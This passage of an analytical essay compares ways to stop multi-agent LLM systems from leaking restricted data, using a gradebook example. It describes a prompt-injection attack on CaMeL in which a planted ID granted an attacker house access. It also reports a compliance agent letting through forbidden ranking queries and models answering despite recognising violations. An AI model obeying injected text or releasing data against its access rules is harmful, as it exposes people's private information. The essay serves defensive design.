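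*AgentCrypt* attaches a policy tag to every cell of the database. In the gradebook, the tag on S5's score would list the teacher and S5 as readers, while the tags on the names would list everyone. When the computation agent requests a cell, the wrapper's retrieval tool encrypts the value under the policy in its tag and gives the agent only the encrypted version. If the agent fetches S5's score of 52 by mistake and passes it on, S2 can't decrypt it. Because the tool encrypts automatically, the agent can't forget to do it or be talked out of it.

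With ordinary public-key encryption, the wrapper would need a separate public key for each policy. Karthikeyan and colleagues instead use identity-based encryption, in which any piece of text can serve as a public key. They use the name of the policy. The scheme has four algorithms:

- Setup creates a master public key *mpk* and a master secret key *msk*.
- Extract(*msk*, ID) creates the secret key for the text ID.
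- Encrypt(*mpk*, ID, *m*) encrypts the message *m* for whoever holds that secret key.
- Decrypt uses the secret key to recover *m*.

The school would run Setup once and give S2 a secret key for the policy "teacher or S2". The wrapper then needs only *mpk* and the tag. Anyone with *msk* can create all the other secret keys, so the school has to keep *msk* away from the agents.

The December 2025 version defines privacy for this kind of retrieval by comparison with an ideal database, which returns a cell if the requester may read it and nothing otherwise. The real system is private if an attacker who controls both agents can't learn more from it than from the ideal one. This standard is demanding and far better than a low error rate. But it covers only requests for individual cells, so questions such as "Who has the lowest score?" need another rule.

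### The intersection rule

For computed results, Karthikeyan and colleagues use an intersection rule: only someone who may read every input may read the result. If R(x) is the set of people who may read x, then

R(f(x₁, …, xₙ)) = R(x₁) ∩ … ∩ R(xₙ).

To find out who has the lowest score, the system has to compare all five scores. Writing T for the teacher, the readers of the answer are

{T, S1} ∩ {T, S2} ∩ {T, S3} ∩ {T, S4} ∩ {T, S5} = {T}.

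Only the teacher can open the answer to a ranking query, because it depends on all five scores. The wrapper applies this restriction without recognising the query as a ranking or even reading the question, so S2 gains nothing by rephrasing. The answers to "Who failed?" and "Did anyone score between 65 and 75?" also depend on all five scores. If S2 asks for their own score if S5 passed and the class average otherwise, the answer depends on at least S2's and S5's scores, and only the teacher may read both. The compliance agent's written rules covered only some of these cases.

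As noted earlier, the rule also keeps the class average from S2 unless the school approves that function separately and gives its result a policy of its own. The gradebook would need two such exceptions:

| Function | Rows it must cover | Who may read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | All five scores | Teacher and students |
| Minimum | All five scores | Teacher and students |
| Anything else | Any | Whoever may read every input |

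Someone has to decide that ranking doesn't belong in the first two rows, which is easy to get wrong if the school approves "statistics" in general. The December 2025 version benchmarks a ranking function on encrypted data alongside sums and sorting. The ranking function returns the rank of every entry in a column, so an administrator who approved all the available functions would release what the compliance agent was supposed to withhold.

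The middle column is also necessary because the model sometimes selects the wrong part of the data. In one example, the question asked for the average of a whole column but also contained a user's ID, and the model selected only that user's row. If S2 mentioned S5 while asking for the class average, the same mistake would return S5's own value, 52, as the "average", and a policy that approved every average would let S2 read it.

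The policy must also depend on the function the system actually ran, not the one the user asked for. In about 4% of cases, the agent used the wrong tool, such as a sum when the user wanted the median. Karthikeyan and colleagues consider this harmless because the sum is also privacy-preserving, but not every substitution is safe. Suppose S2 is allowed to know the lowest score but not the highest. If S2 asked for the lowest and the agent computed the maximum by mistake, a wrapper that checked the question would release 91 to S2, while one that checked the function would release it only to the teacher.

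### Did privacy hold in every case?

Karthikeyan and colleagues report that the compliance agent let through ranking queries that its instructions forbid, but also that "privacy was still guaranteed in 100% of cases". Neither version of the paper shows what the user received, so the claim is hard to interpret.

The encryption in the December 2025 version wouldn't have protected the answer. The compliance agent decrypts each result and encrypts it again for the user, so S2 could have read it. In addition, the answer to a ranking query is an ID, and the framework leaves the ID column unencrypted.

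No tool could look up who had the lowest score, which may be why the system never returned a name. If so, the limited set of tools protected S5, and adding such a tool would remove that protection.

The claim may also rest on a narrow definition of privacy. The paper's guarantee covers "tagged data", meaning cells with a policy. S5's place in the class isn't stored in any cell and has no tag, so revealing it might not count as a failure. The claim would then be true, but its definition of privacy would be weaker than the one in the compliance agent's instructions, under which revealing it is a violation.

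Another of the 100% results comes from a variant without the compliance agent, in which the wrapper encrypts a retrieved value for the person it describes. The experiment tested whether the computation agent passed the right user ID to the tool. It apparently always did, but the wrapper was supposed to make such observations of a model's behaviour unnecessary. With a tag on the cell, the wrapper wouldn't need the agent to supply the ID.

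For the claim to cover ranking queries regardless of what the agents do, the wrapper would have to do four things:

- **Track every cell that influenced the answer**, including cells that the system only compared or used in a condition. If the wrapper looks only at where the word "S5" came from, it finds the column of names, which everyone may read.
- **Keep the resulting policy attached until the answer reaches the user.** An agent that decrypts the answer and encrypts it again for S2 removes the protection.
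- **Take the requester's identity from the login and the permitted readers from the tags**, never from text that a model has written or interpreted.
- **Cover every way out**, including messages to other agents, tool arguments and stored memory.

Ji and colleagues show what can happen when a system neglects the third of these. They attacked CaMeL, which fixes the order of its tool calls before it reads any outside text. A homeowner asked it to give their daughter access to the house, using the ID in a recent message. The attacker had added a line with a different ID to that message, and CaMeL gave the attacker access. It made the right tool calls in the right order, but the ID came from a model's reading of the message.

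The first requirement is hard to meet once raw scores are in a model's context, because nobody can tell which of them the model used, so it is safest to assume it used them all. The revised design is better able to meet these requirements because it puts wrappers between the agents and ties keys to policies. But the revision repeats the old findings on the compliance agent and reports no new result for ranking queries. The researchers could settle the question by publishing what the user could decrypt after each forwarded query.

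### The overall totals

The revised paper reports a total of 914 scenarios, with about 84% correct and 100% private. This total counts the same 144 scenarios four times, once for each type of error, so there are only 482 distinct scenarios. If each of the 144 counts once, and as correct only when none of the four errors occurred, overall correctness falls to about 70%.

The privacy figure stays at 100% either way, but it doesn't prove that the system never leaks. A system that leaked in 0.6% of cases would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 482 independent scenarios without a leak. Karthikeyan and colleagues consider any attack success rate above zero unacceptable. Establishing a rate of zero requires an argument about how the wrapper works, because no finite number of tests can do it. The tests are still useful for finding mistakes in the code.

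### Missing and wrong tags

The wrapper depends on the tags. In the earlier test with deleted policies, the system exposed nothing in any of the 120 queries. Exposing nothing when policies are missing is the right default. The compliance agent, by contrast, is instructed to forward anything that isn't clearly a violation.

A program can easily detect a missing tag, but a wrong tag looks just like a right one. If someone tags S5's score as readable by the whole class, the wrapper will encrypt it so that the whole class can read it.

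A school would write a rule, such as "the teacher and the student in this row may read this score", and let a program tag the thousands of cells. This avoids mistakes in individual cells, but an error in the rule affects every student. Free text is harder to tag. The comment "Unlike S5, S2 handed everything in on time" is in S2's row, so the rule would let S2 read it, although part of it is about S5.

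Karthikeyan and colleagues suggest, as future work, using machine learning to find and tag sensitive information. This would bring a fallible model back into the security system, but more safely than a request filter does, because the model would tag the information before anyone asked a question and a person could review the tags. A filter has to decide in seconds, based on wording the requester chose.

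### What an authorised answer reveals

Even with correct tags, a recipient can infer restricted information from an approved answer. The wrapper can ensure that S2 receives only the class average, but if all the other students except S5 have told S2 their scores, S2 can use the average to calculate S5's. Karthikeyan and colleagues mention differential privacy as a possible addition for this reason.

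Differential privacy adds random noise to answers so that no individual's data can affect them much. Formally, a randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible outputs O,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O].

A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. With ε = 1, changing S5's score could make any given answer at most about 2.7 times as likely.

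The standard differential privacy method for an average adds noise in proportion to how far one person can move it. In a class of five with scores from 0 to 100, one student can move the average by 20 points. With ε = 1, the noise would also average about 20 points, so the assistant might tell S2 that the class average was 54 or 94. In a year group of 200, both figures would fall to about half a point. Differential privacy could work well for the year group but would make the class average useless.

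The noise would defeat the differencing attack described in the section on logging. If S2 asked for the average with and without S5 and subtracted, the estimate of S5's score would be off by about 150 points on average. S2 could reduce the noise by asking the same questions many times, so the school would need to limit the total ε each student can use, or always give the same noisy answer to the same question.

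Differential privacy is a poor solution for rankings. In a class of five, a differentially private answer to "Who has the lowest score?" would often name the wrong student, which would give S5 some deniability but start a false rumour about somebody else. Differential privacy also doesn't determine who may ask what. The teacher needs exact scores and S2 shouldn't get a ranking at all, so the school still needs an access policy.

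### Row-level database security

Row-level security can protect individual scores without any new cryptography. If S2's queries reach the database under S2's own login, the database returns only S2's row, and no mistake by the agent can reveal S5's score. But the database would then compute the "class average" from S2's score alone, as the section on redaction explained. The school therefore has to add a view such as class_summary, which serves the same purpose as an approved function.

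A school with a single gradebook may need only row-level security and a few views. These require fewer resources than *AgentCrypt*'s wrapper, and database administrators already know how to use them. The wrapper offers more when data pass from the database through several agents, because the database can't control a result after releasing it, but encryption still prevents anyone without the key from reading it.

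### SEAGENT: rules about paths

Other systems enforce rules on how data moves between agents and tools. SEAGENT, which Ji and colleagues presented in January 2026, records each request as a graph. The nodes are users, agents, tools and databases, and the arrows show where information has passed between them. Labels describe, for example, whether a tool returns personal data or changes something in the outside world. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the graph with a list of forbidden paths. One published rule prevents an agent from sending email after it has used a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data.

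SEAGENT reduced the attack success rate to zero in benchmarks of injected instructions, poisoned databases, untrusted agents and confused deputies. It completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that relies partly on a language model, had a task success rate up to 34% lower.

These results don't carry over to S2's ranking query. SEAGENT labels whole tools, so the tool that reads the gradebook has the same label whether it fetches S2's score or S5's. Its engine acts when an agent calls a tool, but telling S2 that S5 came last is an ordinary reply, not a tool call. If no rule matches, SEAGENT allows the action.

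In doubtful cases, SEAGENT can ask the user, who may allow the action once or always. This is sensible on a personal phone, where the system protects the user. In the gradebook, the system has to protect S5's score from S2, but SEAGENT would ask S2 whether S2 may see it.

### APPA: recovering from restrictions

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, use labels that are much closer to the intersection rule. A label (R, t) consists of the set R of people who may read the data and a level of trust t. When an agent takes in new data, the labels combine as

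(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)).

The label applies to the agent's whole context, and reading more data can only make it more restrictive. Suppose an agent reads all five scores to compute the average for S2. Its context is now restricted to the teacher. If S2 then asks for their own score in the same conversation, the agent can't give it to them, although it could have before it read all the scores.

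APPA offers several ways around a restriction. An authorised person can approve one exact action without loosening the rules for later ones. Trusted code can turn restricted data into something less restricted, which is how the school would release the average. The agent can also open a temporary branch, a copy of the conversation that reads the restricted data and returns only a value in a fixed format, such as a whole number from 0 to 100. The main conversation keeps its old label if the policy allows it.

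The fixed format prevents the branch from returning a paragraph of private details, but it doesn't verify the content. A branch that should return the average, 74, could return S5's 52 instead, because both are whole numbers in the right range. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge this and let the policy determine whether the value is trusted. Computing the gradebook average in ordinary code would be safer than having a model in a branch do it.

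APPA allowed no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs across three models and two sets of tasks. On the paper's own set of 20 office scenarios, protected agents completed 87–91% of the runs. With enforcement switched off, agents completed 90–92.5%, but 30–39.5% of attacks succeeded. The protection therefore reduced completion only slightly, mainly because of the suggested remedies and branches. One of the models completed only 35.0% of the runs without the remedies and 56.5% without branches.

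APPA reduced task completion more on the second set. Under standard prompts, it completed only 71 of 150 runs that involved stored memory, while a rival configuration completed all 150. But the rival configuration did not protect the stored-memory route, and 103 of 150 attacks on it succeeded when the prompts encouraged the agent to follow embedded instructions.

The tests focus more on agents that attackers try to mislead than on users who deduce things from honest answers. The runs also repeat the same 20 or 24 tasks, so 1,320 runs are much weaker evidence than 1,320 different tasks would be.

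### Permission for effects

Wei and Xiong propose that permissions should describe effects instead of tools. An effect consists of an action, a resource and, where relevant, the recipients and an amount. S2's grant might include "disclose S2's score to S2" and "disclose the class average to S2". Answering the ranking query would have the effect "disclose S5's rank to S2". That effect isn't in the grant, so the system would refuse the query.

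To apply this, the system needs a description of what each tool call can do, which Wei and Xiong call an effect contract. They prove that every effect stays within the grant if each contract lists all the effects its call can have and every effect passes through a checkpoint. They also prove that neither delegation nor instructions in a document can expand permissions.

The proofs hold only if the contracts are correct. Someone has to notice that a query which sorts students by score discloses their ranking. If the contract for "run a database query" lists only the column of names, the check will pass and S2 will learn who came last. Wei and Xiong acknowledge that a wrong contract breaks the guarantee silently. They haven't yet measured how their model works in practice, so it is unknown how much usefulness is lost.

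The table shows how each approach would probably handle three questions from S2. It assumes correct tags, labels and contracts.

| Enforcement | "What is my score?" | "What is the class average?" | "Who has the lowest score?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row-level security with S2's login | 78 | 78 (wrong) | S2 (wrong) |
| Intersection rule alone | 78 | Only the teacher can read it | Only the teacher can read it |
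| Intersection rule with an approved average | 78 | 74 | Only the teacher can read it |
| SEAGENT's rules about paths | 78 | 74 | S5 |
| APPA with trusted code for the average | 78 | 74 | Refuses |
| Effect-based grant | 78 | 74 | Refuses |

The approaches that give three good results all need somebody to approve the average in advance and leave the ranking out.

### What remains for a language model

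When code enforces access, a language model can still make the system faster and more pleasant to use. *AgentCrypt* includes an optional check of this kind. An agent first decides whether the requester is authorised, and if not, it skips the encryption to save computing time. If it wrongly lets a request through, the requester still lacks the key to open the answer. The check can save a lot of time when the system computes on encrypted data. In Karthikeyan and colleagues' benchmarks, sorting 50 encrypted values took about 150 seconds, and an early refusal would spare S2 that wait for an answer it can't read. Refusing early also keeps unnecessary private data out of the agents' contexts.

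The model can also explain the refusal, whereas a wrapper or database would typically return an error. Fei and colleagues point out that checking a finished query can't show whether the system missed a permitted way to answer. A model could tell S2 that it can't reveal who came last but that the lowest score was 52.

The filter can forward requests more readily than one that works alone, because the code limits the damage. A wrongly forwarded request now mostly wastes time, but a wrong refusal still leaves the teacher without an answer. The wrapper also guards against the models that recognised a violation and answered anyway, since it checks only their output, not their reasoning.

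A model is also well suited to flagging suspicious requests. The wrapper treats S2's fifth disguised attempt to find out S5's score exactly like an innocent first question, but a model that reads the requests could detect the pattern and alert the school office. It should send alerts sparingly, because people who get too many stop reading them. Wei and Xiong make a similar point about approval requests and treat fatigue as a security weakness in itself.

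The filter remains the only automatic safeguard for rules that exist only in prose. For example, if a teacher who is also S1's parent asks how S1's rivals did, every tag and key permits the answer.
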